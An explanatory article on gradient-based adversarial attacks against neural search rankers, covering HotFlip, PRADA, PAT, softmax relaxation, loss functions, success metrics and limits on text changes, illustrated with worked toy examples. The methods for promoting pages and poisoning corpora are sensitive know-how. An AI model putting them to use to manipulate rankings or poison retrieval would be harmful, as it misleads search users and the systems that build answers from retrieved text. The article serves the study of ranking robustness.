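# Gradient-based attacks on neural ranking models

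## Neural rankers and what an attack on them tries to do

A neural ranking model, or ranker, is a neural network that takes a search query and a document and returns a numerical relevance score. A search system lists documents from the highest score to the lowest. A gradient-based attack changes a few words of a document to raise or lower its score, and with it the document's place in the list. The attack uses derivatives of a neural network to find those words. Outside the laboratory, the motive is mostly commercial, because a web page gets more visitors when it appears near the top of the results.

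### Search in two stages

Rankers of this kind are too slow to score a whole collection for every query, so search systems work in two stages. A fast first stage retrieves a short list of candidates, and the ranker reorders only those. In research the first stage is usually BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 matches exact words, so every candidate has to contain at least one word of the query (*Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, 2019). In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) gave the ranker 1,000 candidates. Most attack experiments use 100.

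The second stage makes a large difference. On one standard benchmark, BM25 alone scored 16.7 and Nogueira and Cho's larger ranker scored 36.5. Each query's score is 100 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten, and the benchmark score is the average over all queries.

The division into stages also limits what an attacker can gain by fooling the ranker, because the ranker never scores a document that the first stage does not fetch. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates retrieval attacks, which try to get a document into the candidate list, from ranking attacks, which move a document that is already there. Most of the literature on cross-encoders, the most common type of ranker, concerns ranking attacks. For instance, *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues,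 2026) replaces the original document with the changed one in the same list of 100 and has the ranker sort the list again, without rerunning BM25. This leaves out a risk that a real attacker might face, because an edit that removes a query word can lower the document's BM25 score and push it off the candidate list.

### Four kinds of ranker

A cross-encoder processes the query and document together. Nogueira and Cho built theirs from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They join the query and the passage into one text of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), run it through the network, and convert the result into a probability that the passage is relevant. They cut off anything past the limit, so only the beginning of a long web page affects its score.

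Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, started instead from T5, a model that takes text in and writes text out. They trained it to write "true" after a relevant document and "false" after an irrelevant one. To rank, they look only at the raw numbers z that the model assigns to these two words and compute

score = e^z(true) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false)).

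Later papers call this ranker monoT5. Although it is built to write text, it too ends in one smooth number.

A dense retriever encodes the query and the document separately. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) uses two BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages. Each turns its text into a vector of 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the system can compute millions of passage vectors in advance, which makes it fast enough to replace BM25 in the first stage. It can also match different words with similar meanings. The paper gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain".

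The newest type of ranker is the large language model, which *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) investigated early on. Commonly, the prompt contains the query and several passages, and the model outputs a ranking of them. Such a ranker may not give relevance scores, but an attacker who has its parameters can still compute the gradient of the probability of a particular answer.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

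Text must be converted to numbers before a neural network can process it. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may become two or three. A table inside the network then gives each token its embedding, a fixed list of numbers (768 of them in the basic version of BERT). After training, tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. The network computes the score from the embeddings using arithmetic that is smooth enough to differentiate.

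Suppose someone raises one number in one token's embedding by a tiny amount and leaves the rest alone. The score changes slightly, and the ratio of that change to the change in the number is a partial derivative. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives, one for each number in each embedding. Software computes them all in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and examines the gradient for the text's embeddings.

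If a toy embedding is (0.2, −0.5) and the gradient of the score at that point is (3, −1), shifting the embedding to (0.3, −0.6) should raise the score by about 3 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.4. But there may be no token at (0.3, −0.6). The vocabulary is finite, so an attacker has to settle for an existing token, probably some distance away, where the estimate is less reliable because it holds only for small steps. Attacks differ considerably in how they use the gradient to choose a token.

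### The goal in symbols

Write q for the query, d for the original document and d′ for the changed one, and let Rank be the position in the list, with 1 at the top. The goal, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, define it, is to

find d′ with Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε.

The first condition is that the document rises by at least one place. The second is that the similarity between the old and new text is at least ε. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the document with a copy of the top result.

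Other papers formalise "a small change" differently. The survey by Liu and colleagues combines both aims in one quantity to maximise, in essence K − Rank(q, d′) + λ · Sim(d, d′), where K is the number of top results that matter and λ sets the weight given to similarity. Here a big enough rise in rank can outweigh some loss of similarity, whereas the threshold version allows no further loss once the text has reached ε. *RobustMask* (2025), a paper on defences, caps the number of changed words at R. None of these defines "same meaning". For example, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while swapping in many harmless synonyms can exceed a strict word limit without changing the meaning.

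The attacks described so far promote a document; demotion reverses the first inequality. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) tested both on lists of 100 documents, minimising the score to push down documents from the upper half and maximising it to lift documents from the lower half. Promotion is the natural case on the web, where people edit their own pages. To demote a rival's page, an attacker would need a way to write on it, such as a comment field. Wang and colleagues' second reason for studying demotion was to learn which words a ranker wrongly treats as signs of irrelevance.

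Attacks on neural rankers can be local or global. In a local attack, the attacker chooses words for one query and one document. In a global attack, the attacker looks for a single short set of words that works across a set of queries, by minimising or maximising the average score over that set. This is harder because the words can't be tailored to a single query. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) describes an intermediate attack, which targets a group of related queries. Its success measure counts a document only if it rises in the ranking for at least a chosen percentage of those queries.

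### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model, and Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its exact gradient. In the two kinds of black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe outputs. A score-based attacker sees each candidate's relevance score, while a decision-based attacker sees only rank positions, and only for the part of the list that the search engine displays.

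Unlike a decision-based attacker, a score-based attacker can detect improvements too small to change a document's rank. If an edit raises a document's score from 0.41 to 0.43 and the next document up has 0.45, the score-based attacker learns that the edit helped and builds on it, while the decision-based attacker sees the same position as before. Wu and colleagues work in the decision-based setting because real search engines show the ranking but not the scores.

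Neither kind of black-box access supplies a gradient, so the attacker usually trains a substitute model, another ranker, on the target's outputs and computes gradients from that instead. Search suits this approach fairly well because every query returns a whole ranked list, which, as Liu and colleagues note, gives the attacker plenty of training data.

### How papers measure an attack

The most common measure is the success rate, which in most of these papers is the share of attacked documents that end up ranked higher than they started. Under this definition, an attack that moves a document from rank 90 to rank 89 counts the same as one that moves it from rank 90 to rank 1.

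| Measure | From 90 to 89 | From 90 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a success | yes | yes |
| Rank boost (places gained) | 1 | 89 |
| Reaches the top ten | no | yes |
| Places gained ÷ original rank | 1.1% | 98.9% |

A method that always produced the first result and one that always produced the second would both have a success rate of 100%, so the rate is hard to interpret without one of the other rows.

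Rank boost is the average number of places gained. This average can hide uneven results, since one document that rises 90 places and eight that stay put give the same figure as nine documents that rise ten places each. Top-k rates partly address this by counting the documents that reach, say, the first ten or fifty places. *EMPRA* (2024) counts only documents that started outside the top k, whereas *Led to Mislead* (2026) defines the rate as the share of targets inside the top ten or fifty after the attack. The two definitions agree only if no target started in the top k. These cut-offs matter to later stages of a system as well as to people reading the first page. In the pipeline that Nogueira and Cho describe, the top ten or fifty documents go to a module that writes an answer, so a move from 55 to 48 may help an attacker more than one from 90 to 60. Karmakar and colleagues make a similar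 point about systems that discard the lower part of the list between stages.

The normalised rank shift is the number of places a document moves divided by a measure of how far it could move, but papers disagree on the divisor. Wang and colleagues intend to divide by the largest possible shift, which they give as 100 minus the original rank for lists of 100. That works for demotion, because a document at rank 10 can fall at most 90 places. For the promotion from 90 to 1, the same formula would give 890%, and the sensible divisor is the original rank minus one. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) divides by the original rank, as in the table's last row, and records zero when the document fails to reach the candidate list.

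Two further measures describe the text. Perturbation percentage is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the document. It depends heavily on document length. One changed word is 1.7% of a 58-word passage but less than 0.1% of a 1,129-word page, the average lengths in the two collections that Wu and colleagues use. Semantic similarity is the Sim in the formal goal. A separate network, the sentence encoder, turns each version of the text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Led to Mislead* instead uses BERTScore, which compares the texts token by token, so a score of 0.95 there does not mean the same thing as 0.95 from a sentence encoder.

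The choice of target documents also matters. Wu and colleagues attack nine documents for each of 200 queries, one from each band of ten between ranks 11 and 100. They leave out the top ten because those need no promotion.

### The test collections

Three collections recur in these experiments:

- MS MARCO comes from queries that people typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, and exists as 8.8 million short passages or 3.2 million full documents.
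- TREC Deep Learning, part of a long-running evaluation programme for search systems, adds small sets of carefully judged queries over MS MARCO, 43 for 2019 and 54 for 2020.
- ClueWeb09 is a crawl of the web from 2009; experiments often use its 50-million-page "B" portion, whose pages are often longer than BERT's 512-token limit.

MS MARCO marks about one passage per query as relevant, so a randomly chosen target nearly always lacks a relevance label. Such a target is a convenient stand-in for a page that should not rank higher, though some unlabelled passages will be good answers. Results on the TREC sets need caution because the sets are small. The success rate is an average over queries, so with 43 queries, a single one can shift it by 2.3 percentage points.

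### Keyword stuffing, the older method

People manipulated rankings long before rankers were neural. The simplest technique is keyword stuffing, called term spamming in the research literature, in which a page's author repeats likely search terms in the text, title or hidden description. Wu and colleagues use a version of this as a baseline, choosing a random point in the document and overwriting the words that follow with query terms. A variant called stitching uses words from sentences in higher-ranked documents instead.

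Neither baseline needs a gradient, a substitute model or any knowledge of the ranker. Stuffing also works on neural rankers, because exact matches with the query still strongly affect their scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can be significant but set the method aside because it is easy to detect. Spam filters have looked for unusual concentrations of query words for years, and a human reader notices the same word five times in a row. But according to the same survey, the detector that most attack papers use responds only to added query terms and also misclassifies pages. Since stuffing already raises documents with little effort, a gradient-based attack has to do so with fewer or less conspicuous changes. Passing a filter built to catch repeated query words is weak evidence that it has.

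## How a gradient picks the words to change

A gradient describes the effect of only tiny changes to a token's embedding, but replacing a word moves the embedding all the way to another word's vector. Nearly all of the space between words is empty, since BERT has only about 30,000 tokens in 768 dimensions. Wang and colleagues contrast this with images, where an attacker can change each pixel by as little as they like.

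An attacker can use the gradient in four ways: to rank a document's words by how strongly the score depends on them, to estimate how a particular word swap would change the score, to move an embedding to a better position before looking for a real word nearby, or to adjust a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. All four need a quantity to differentiate, and the rank itself is unsuitable.

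### From a rank to a loss

A document's rank changes only when its score passes a competitor's, so the derivative of the rank is zero almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues differentiate the score instead. Wu and colleagues use a pairwise hinge loss, which Karmakar and colleagues later adopted:

L = Σ max(0, β − f(q, d) + f(q, d′)).

In this formula, f is the ranker's score, d is the document under attack in its current wording, and d′ now stands for each of the other documents in the list, its competitors, in turn. The margin β is often 1. A competitor adds nothing to the loss if d outscores it by at least β. Otherwise, it adds the amount by which d falls short of that lead.

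Suppose the document scores 2.0 and four competitors score 3.5, 2.4, 1.3 and 0.6. With β = 1, they add 2.5, 1.4, 0.3 and 0 to the loss, for a total of 4.2. The competitor at 1.3 still adds to the loss because it trails the document by only 0.7, which is less than β.

The gradient of this loss turns out to be simple if the ranker scores each document separately, as cross-encoders and dense retrievers do. Changing d then leaves every f(q, d′) as it was. A competitor inside the margin (ahead of the document, or behind it by less than β) adds β − f(q, d) + f(q, d′), and the gradient of that with respect to d's embeddings is −∇f(q, d). A competitor outside the margin adds a constant zero, which has no gradient. If k competitors are inside the margin, the total is

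∇L = −k ∇f(q, d).

In the example k is 3, so raising the document's score by 0.1, from 2.0 to 2.1, lowers the loss by 0.3, from 4.2 to 3.9. Lowering the hinge loss therefore moves the embeddings in the same direction as raising the score, and only the size of the gradient differs.

If the ranker's scores are probabilities, no document can lead another by more than 1. With a margin of 1, every competitor therefore stays inside the margin, and k, the number of competitors inside it, is the same at every step. The hinge loss is then a constant minus a fixed multiple of the attacked document's score.

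When the hinge loss reaches zero, its gradient vanishes. This is harmless if the attacker computes the loss on the target model, because the document already ranks first by at least the required margin. But a substitute model may rank the document first while the target model still ranks it 40th. The hinge loss then gives no signal for further changes, although the substitute's raw score still has a gradient.

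The factor k does matter when the objective includes something besides one query's score. If the attacker sums the loss over several queries, the gradient becomes −Σ k_q ∇f(q, d), so a query on which the document still has many competitors to beat gets more weight than one on which it is nearly first. If the attacker adds a penalty for clumsy language, the penalty has more influence as k falls. The derivation fails for a language model that reads several passages in one prompt, because editing one passage can change the scores of the others.

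*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacked text with a single competitor, the top-ranked passage, which it calls the anchor. A substitute model gives a probability p that the attacked text outranks the anchor, and the loss is −log p. Because the network encodes the two texts separately, the gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the attacked text's own output (in this network, the difference between two output numbers). The factor 1 − p falls to 0.1 at p = 0.9 but, unlike the gradient of the hinge loss, never reaches zero.

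### Ranking words by sensitivity

Once the attacker has a loss, the cheapest use of its gradient is to find the words worth changing. Wu and colleagues give the i-th token the importance

I_i = ‖∂L/∂e_i‖²,

where e_i is the token's embedding. This is the sum of the squares of that token's partial derivatives. A token with gradient (0.5, 2) has importance 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and one with gradient (1, 1) has importance 2. Wu and colleagues sort the tokens by this number and attack only the top m, which keeps the number of changed words low.

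The attack uses the gradient's norm because it measures how much a small move can change the loss. Among all moves of some small length δ, the one along the gradient changes the loss most, by about δ times the norm. The hinge loss multiplies every token's importance by the same k², so it doesn't change their order. The attacker would get the same list from the score alone, unless k is zero, which makes every token tie at zero.

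But there may be no acceptable replacement in the direction of the gradient. Suppose a token's gradient is (3, 0), so its importance is 9, but its only acceptable replacements lie in the direction (0, 1). Swapping it gains nothing to first order. A token with gradient (1, 1) and a replacement in the same direction would be a better choice, even though its importance is only 2. Squaring also discards the sign, so the measure can't distinguish a word that lowers the document's score from a query word that already raises it a lot and that the attacker should leave alone.

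Karmakar and colleagues use the gradient norm to insert a word instead of replacing one, although the gradient at a token describes the effect of changing that token, not of adding a word next to it. They therefore use the norm only to shortlist the 20 positions with the largest values. They insert the word at each position in turn, run the ranker on all 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score. A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that such checking is worthwhile. On ClueWeb09, adversarial tokens at the start of a document moved it much further in the ranking than tokens at the positions with the largest gradients.

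### Estimating the effect of a swap

To choose a new word, the attacker needs to know what each candidate would do to the score. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated this from the gradient. If x is the old token's embedding, v the new one's, and ∇f the gradient of the score at x, then

gain ≈ (v − x) · ∇f.

This is the first-order Taylor approximation, the same calculation as for a tiny shift of an embedding, applied to a whole word.

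HotFlip began as an attack on a news classifier that read text character by character. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the character that is present and a 0 for every other. They estimate the effect of replacing a with b as the derivative for b's entry minus the derivative for a's. This is equivalent to the embedding version of the formula because an embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector. By the chain rule, the derivative for b's entry is v_b · ∇f, and subtracting the derivative for a's entry gives (v_b − v_a) · ∇f.

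In an invented two-dimensional example, the old word has the embedding x = (1, 0), and the gradient of the score there is (0.5, 2). Three candidates could replace it. For candidate a, the difference v − x is (−0.2, 0.6), so the estimated gain is −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.1. The last column shows what the attacker would find by making each swap and running the ranker.

| Candidate | Embedding | Distance from x | Estimated gain | True gain |
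|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| b | (2, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| c | (−1, 1.5) | 2.50 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

An attacker who trusts the estimate picks c, the worst of the three. One who runs the ranker on all three picks a.

The estimate is popular because it takes so little computation. For a document of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, finding the best single swap by trial would take 100 × 30,000, or 3 million, runs of the ranker. With the gradient, one forward pass (computing the score), one backward pass and a dot product for each swap are enough to estimate the effects of all 3 million. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, reported that computing these products for the whole vocabulary took less computation than one forward pass in every model they considered.

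To rank candidates for a single position, an attacker can drop the term x · ∇f, which is the same for all of them, and sort by v · ∇f. In the example, v · ∇f is 1.6 for a, 1.2 for b and 2.5 for c, each 0.5 above the estimated gain, so the order is the same. An attacker who compares swaps at different positions needs the full formula, because both x and the gradient differ between positions.

Wang and colleagues apply the formula directly to a BERT ranker's relevance score. The formula needs an x to start from, so to add tokens rather than replace them, they first insert placeholders and then swap each one for a real token. They repeat the search until the score stops improving.

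### Why the estimate fails for distant words

The first-order formula treats the score as a flat slope. A real network's score curves, and the next term of the Taylor series measures how much:

gain = (v − x) · ∇f + ½ (v − x)ᵀ H (v − x) + …

H is the matrix of second derivatives at x. The first term grows in proportion to the distance from x, and the second grows with the square of that distance, so a swap twice as far away in the same direction has twice the estimated gain and about four times the error.

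Candidate c shows the effect. Its estimated gain is 2.0 and its true gain is 0.4, an error of 1.6. If the second-order term accounts for all of that error, a word halfway between x and c would have an estimated gain of 1.0 and an error of 0.4, so its true gain would be 0.6, higher than c's. The formula still gives c the higher estimate, because along any direction in which the score rises, the estimate grows with distance from x.

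Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate makes the error worse. Among 30,000 candidates, that word is likely to be one whose score the formula overestimates, and the estimate can be furthest off for distant words. Distance is only a rough guide to the error, because the score can curve more in one direction than in another. In the table, b is further from x than a is, yet its estimate is off by 0.1 and a's by 0.2. The second-order term takes a lot of computation for real embeddings, so attackers generally check candidates by running the model.

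Swaps can also interfere with each other. A word from the query may help a lot on its own but add little if a neighbouring swap has already introduced it. The gradient at the original text does not capture these interactions, so an attacker who uses it to choose several swaps at once is adding up estimates that are each valid only if the other words stay unchanged.

### Rescoring and beam search

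Ebrahimi and colleagues handled the interference by recomputing the gradient after every change. The estimated effect of three changes is the sum of three estimates, each computed on the text with the earlier changes already made. They did not rank the candidates by the true loss, so in the worked example their method would still choose c.

Later attacks use the formula to shortlist the K candidates with the highest estimates, then put each into the text, run the model and choose by the true result. Wallace and colleagues, who attacked classifiers, question-answering models and a text generator, found that testing several candidates per position (typically 20) instead of only the first greatly improved their results. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, test 100 candidates at each step and accept the best only if it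 beats the current text. This guards against the failure in the example, because no step can make the text worse on the queries the attacker tests.

The number of candidates to keep, K, depends on how inaccurate the estimates are. In the example, K = 2 is enough because the shortlist then contains c and a. With K = 1, the attacker tests only c, finds a gain of 0.4 and misses a. A larger K requires more forward passes, and only a shortlist of the whole vocabulary is guaranteed to include the best word.

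When an attack changes several words, the best first word may not belong to the best pair. Suppose one candidate for the first position gains 1.0 and another gains 0.9. The best second word adds 0.2 after the first candidate, for a total of 1.2, and 0.6 after the other, for a total of 1.5. A greedy search keeps only the best candidate at each step, so it ends with 1.2. Beam search keeps the best B partial texts, extends each with its K candidates, and cuts the list back to B. With B = 2, it keeps both first words and finds the pair that totals 1.5.

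The benefit of beam search varies with the task. Wallace and colleagues found that it gave little or no improvement against text classifiers but helped substantially against question-answering models, where the several words of a trigger had to work together. Ebrahimi and colleagues, however, found that beam search did better than greedy search against their news classifier, particularly when they required the classifier to be highly confident in the wrong answer. A beam of 10 fooled it on more than 90% of articles even when they required at least 90% confidence. None of these models is a ranker, so the results don't show how much a wider beam would improve a ranking attack.

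An attacker also has to publish text, which the ranker's tokeniser then converts into tokens. If an optimised trigger consists of word pieces, the tokeniser may join or split them differently, so the ranker scores a different sequence from the one the attacker tested. Wallace and colleagues turn the trigger back into text after each replacement and tokenise it again. They found that retokenising rarely disturbed the search for triggers of three to six pieces.

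### Moving the embeddings first

HotFlip extrapolates from the old word to each possible new one. An attacker can instead take many small steps, recompute the gradient at each, and choose a word only at the end. The first-order estimate is reasonably accurate over such short steps.

Wu and colleagues do this in PRADA, their black-box attack. They move the embeddings of all m important tokens at once, by the rule

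e ← e − α g / ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the hinge loss and α sets the step size. Dividing by the squared norm has a neat consequence. To first order, a step changes the loss by −α g · g / ‖g‖², which is just −α. Every step should therefore lower the loss by about the same amount, however steep or flat the slope. Where the gradient is small, the embeddings have to travel further to achieve it. Since g is −k∇f, this includes the late stage of an attack, when few competitors are left inside the margin.

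The method is a version of projected gradient descent, which researchers developed for images. After each step, the original pulls the picture back into a small region around its starting point so the change stays invisible. Wu and colleagues dropped this limit because it kept the embeddings too close to their starting points and gave poor results. A limit on distance also makes less sense for text, because the reader sees only the word the attacker finally chooses, not the embeddings.

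The final choice of a word is the weak point. In the worked example, a step of length 0.3 along the gradient takes x to about (1.07, 0.29). The original word is still the closest, at a distance of 0.30 compared with 0.41 for a, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. A step of length 0.5 reaches (1.12, 0.49), where a is the closest word. An attack that rounds after every small step can therefore take many steps without changing the word.

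This may partly explain why Wallace and colleagues found that HotFlip's linear estimate converged faster than taking a small step and then rounding to the nearest embedding. They used the linear estimate in all their experiments.

PRADA avoids the standstill by taking all its steps before it rounds, and by choosing only among synonyms of the original word, so it can't return to the original. It picks the synonym whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the moved vector. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can lead to a different choice than ordinary distance. After the 0.3 step in the example, a is closer than b by ordinary distance, but b has the higher cosine similarity, at 0.98 to 0.93. After the 0.5 step, a is closer by both measures. Neither measure uses the ranker's score, so the closest synonym isn't necessarily the most effective one, and PRADA checks each replacement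 against the real ranking before keeping it.

A synonym made of several word pieces has no single embedding, so Wu and colleagues average the embeddings of its pieces. Because the ranker never receives this average as input, using it adds some error to the comparison.

The advantage of moving the embeddings over estimating swaps one at a time is that all the important words move together, and each new gradient is computed from their current positions. But if the low loss depends on the exact positions of several vectors, rounding each one to a nearby word may make the loss much higher.

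### Mixing the whole vocabulary

The fourth operation lets each position hold a mixture of words. Song, Rush and Shmatikov used it in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) to write texts that a model scores as relevant to an unrelated query. Liu, Kang and colleagues adapted it to build triggers with a substitute ranker.

Each position in the trigger gets a vector z with one number for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

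p_w = e^(z_w/τ) / Σ_u e^(z_u/τ).

The sum runs over all words u, and τ is the temperature. The model receives the weighted average of all the word embeddings, m = Σ p_w v_w. Every step from z to the score is smooth, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the score with respect to z and improve z by gradient ascent.

The temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a real word. Suppose the only available words are a, b and c from the worked example, with z = (2, 1, 0). At τ = 1 their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the mixture lies at (0.93, 0.56), which doesn't match any word. At τ = 0.25 the weights are 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero, and the mixture lies at (0.82, 0.59), very near a. As τ approaches zero, the mixture approaches the word with the largest z.

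It might seem safest to use a very low temperature from the start, but the formula for the gradient shows the cost. For word w, the derivative of the score S is

∂S/∂z_w = (p_w / τ) (v_w − m) · ∇S.

The second part is HotFlip's estimate with the mixture m in place of the old word x. Gradient ascent raises the weight of words estimated to be better than the current mixture and lowers the weight of those estimated to be worse. The factor p_w scales each adjustment by the word's current share of the mixture. At a very low temperature, one word has nearly all the weight, so the others have almost no gradient and can hardly enter the mixture. The dominant word's weight barely changes either, because its v_w − m is close to zero.

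Song and colleagues turn the mixtures back into real words with a beam search from left to right. At the first position, they take the K words with the largest z and score each by running the model with that word in place and mixtures in all later positions. They keep the best few, fix those words, and move to the next position. The mixtures approximate the words still to come, so each word is tested with some later context, which a plain left-to-right search lacks. They found that just taking the word with the largest z at each position gave worse results, because it discards what the optimisation learned about the other high-scoring words.

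If the score can still improve, the attack starts another round from the words it just found. Giving the current word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0 would leave the others with no gradient, for the reason above. The attack therefore uses label smoothing, which gives the current word a weight of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder ε equally among the rest of the vocabulary.

The operation also combines easily with a language model, a network that predicts the next word. Song and colleagues' second variant builds the text one word at a time and starts each z from the language model's scores for the next word. A few gradient steps then shift z towards words that raise the similarity score. Testing every word in the vocabulary exactly would take one forward pass per word, so they test only the K words with the largest weights after the shift. Liu, Kang and colleagues use the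 same method but also raise the z of words that occur in the anchor passage, so this bonus, and not only the gradient, accounts for some of the words in their triggers.

Song and colleagues compared the relaxation with a HotFlip baseline on four tasks, and the unconstrained version of the relaxation did better on all of them. On a set of sentence pairs for paraphrase detection, for example, it fooled the model in 97.8% of cases, compared with 67.3% for HotFlip. Some of the difference may come from the relaxation's more thorough search. The HotFlip baseline rescored its top K words but followed a single greedy path, while the relaxation used beam search and repeated rounds.

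### What each operation costs

The operations differ in how many gradients they need and how often they run the model on real words. The table compares them on a hypothetical task of choosing five words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It assumes 20 candidates per position, a beam width of 5, and 50 steps for methods that take small steps. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and testing a text takes one forward pass.

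| Operation | Gradients | Tests of real words |
|---|---|---|
| Rank words by gradient norm | 1 | none (finds positions only) |
| HotFlip estimate, greedy, no rescoring | 5 | none |
| HotFlip estimate with rescoring and beam search | up to 25 | up to 500 |
| Move embeddings, then take the closest synonym | 50 | 5 |
| Softmax mixture with beam search | 50 per round | up to 500 per round |
| Try every word at each position, greedy, no gradient | none | 150,000 |

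Even the gradient method that takes the most passes uses a small fraction of the number required by trial and error. The gap grows with the length of the text when the attacker also has to choose where to make the changes. For r changes, a beam of width b, a text of length L and a vocabulary of size |V|, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the number of passes is proportional to b × r for their search and b × r × L × |V| for exact testing.

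The softmax mixture also needs more memory. For five positions, it has 150,000 values to optimise (5 × 30,000), compared with 3,840 (5 × 768) for moving the embeddings directly.

In practice, the number of queries can affect the running time more than the choice of operation. Li and colleagues timed a HotFlip attack that writes a 50-token passage to match many queries at once in dense retrievers. The attack runs for up to 5,000 iterations with 100 candidates in each, or up to 500,000 candidate texts per passage. An existing implementation averaged four hours per passage on one graphics processor, mostly spent accumulating gradients for each query-passage pair.

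Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes on the same hardware by replacing each batch of queries with its average vector. For a dense retriever that scores by dot product, the shortcut is exact within a batch, because the average of a passage's dot products with several query vectors equals its dot product with their average. The attacker can compute that average once and reuse it throughout the search. A cross-encoder has no separate query vector to average, so optimizing one trigger for 100 queries requires running the model 100 times for every candidate.

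## Limits that keep the changed text natural

Attacks on images can stay invisible by keeping every pixel within a small distance ε of its original value. Text has no equivalent limit because, as *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out, readers can perceive any change to it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of changing "summer's" to "winter's" in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the line grammatical but changes its meaning.

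Bounding the distance between embeddings doesn't reliably preserve meaning, because a bound loose enough to allow synonyms can also allow opposites. Opposites such as "east" and "west" have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts.

An attacker has to decide what the edit should preserve. Morris and colleagues list meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and an unsuspicious appearance. An edit can preserve some of these and not others. "Shall I compares thee" and "Am I gonna compare thee" both keep the meaning of the original line, but the first breaks the grammar and the second looks out of place in a sonnet.

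In ranking, preserving a page's meaning helps hide the attack and also ensures that any rise in rank is an error, since the page is no more relevant than before. If an edit makes the page a better answer to the query, the higher rank is correct.

### Where a limit enters the search

An attacker can apply a limit by restricting the candidates beforehand, adding a penalty to the objective, or rejecting finished documents that violate it. The choice affects which word the attack selects. For instance, the earlier worked example, where the original word is at x = (1, 0), could require a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between x and its replacement.

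| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine with x | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| b | (2, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| c | (−1, 1.5) | −0.55 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Restricting the candidates beforehand removes c. The attacker then chooses a, which has the higher estimated gain of the remaining two and also the highest true gain.

An attacker who checks the limits only on finished documents may choose a replacement word for its estimated gain, then discard it because the resulting text breaks a limit. Unless the search tries another candidate, the original word stays and the gain is zero. Checking this late wastes work, but it suits properties that depend on the whole text, such as a document's similarity to the original.

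With a penalty, the attacker maximises the estimated gain plus λ times the cosine. At λ = 0.5, c still wins, with a score of 1.72 against 1.50 for a. At λ = 1, a wins with 1.90. At λ = 3, b wins because it is closest in direction to the original word, although it is less effective than a. A penalty does not guarantee a minimum cosine, because a large enough gain can outweigh any low value.

Here the limit happened to remove the candidate with the most misleading estimate because the toy example uses one set of vectors for everything. Real attacks measure synonymy in a separate vector space, so a word can count as a synonym and still be far from the original in the ranker's embeddings.

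PAT (Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger), the attack that Liu, Kang and colleagues built with a substitute ranker, uses a penalty. It writes a short trigger one word at a time and inserts it into a passage. If t is the trigger so far, each step looks for the word w that maximises

s(q, t w) + λ₁ log P(t w) + λ₂ N(d, t w).

Here s is the substitute's ranking score, P is the probability a language model assigns to the trigger, and N is a next-sentence score between 0 and 1 for how well the trigger follows the passage d. The weights are λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.8. A word that is ten times less likely than another loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, but still scores higher overall if it raises s by more than that and N is the same. Raising N from 0 to 1 adds 0.8.

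### Caps on changed words

The simplest limit counts changes. For an attack that only replaces words, it is

number of positions i with wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ ≤ m.

Wu and colleagues allow PRADA to change at most 50 tokens in a full document and 20 in a passage. Attacks that insert text limit the length of the insertion instead. PAT, for example, uses six-word triggers in its main experiments.

Edit distance, one of the measures in *Led to Mislead*, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Comparing the texts position by position overstates the change when an attack inserts a word, because every word after it shifts.

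A cap on the number of changes doesn't control which words the attack changes or where they are. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" counts as one word changed, the same as substituting a harmless synonym. Counting characters is no better, since "expensive" and "inexpensive" have opposite meanings but differ by two letters.

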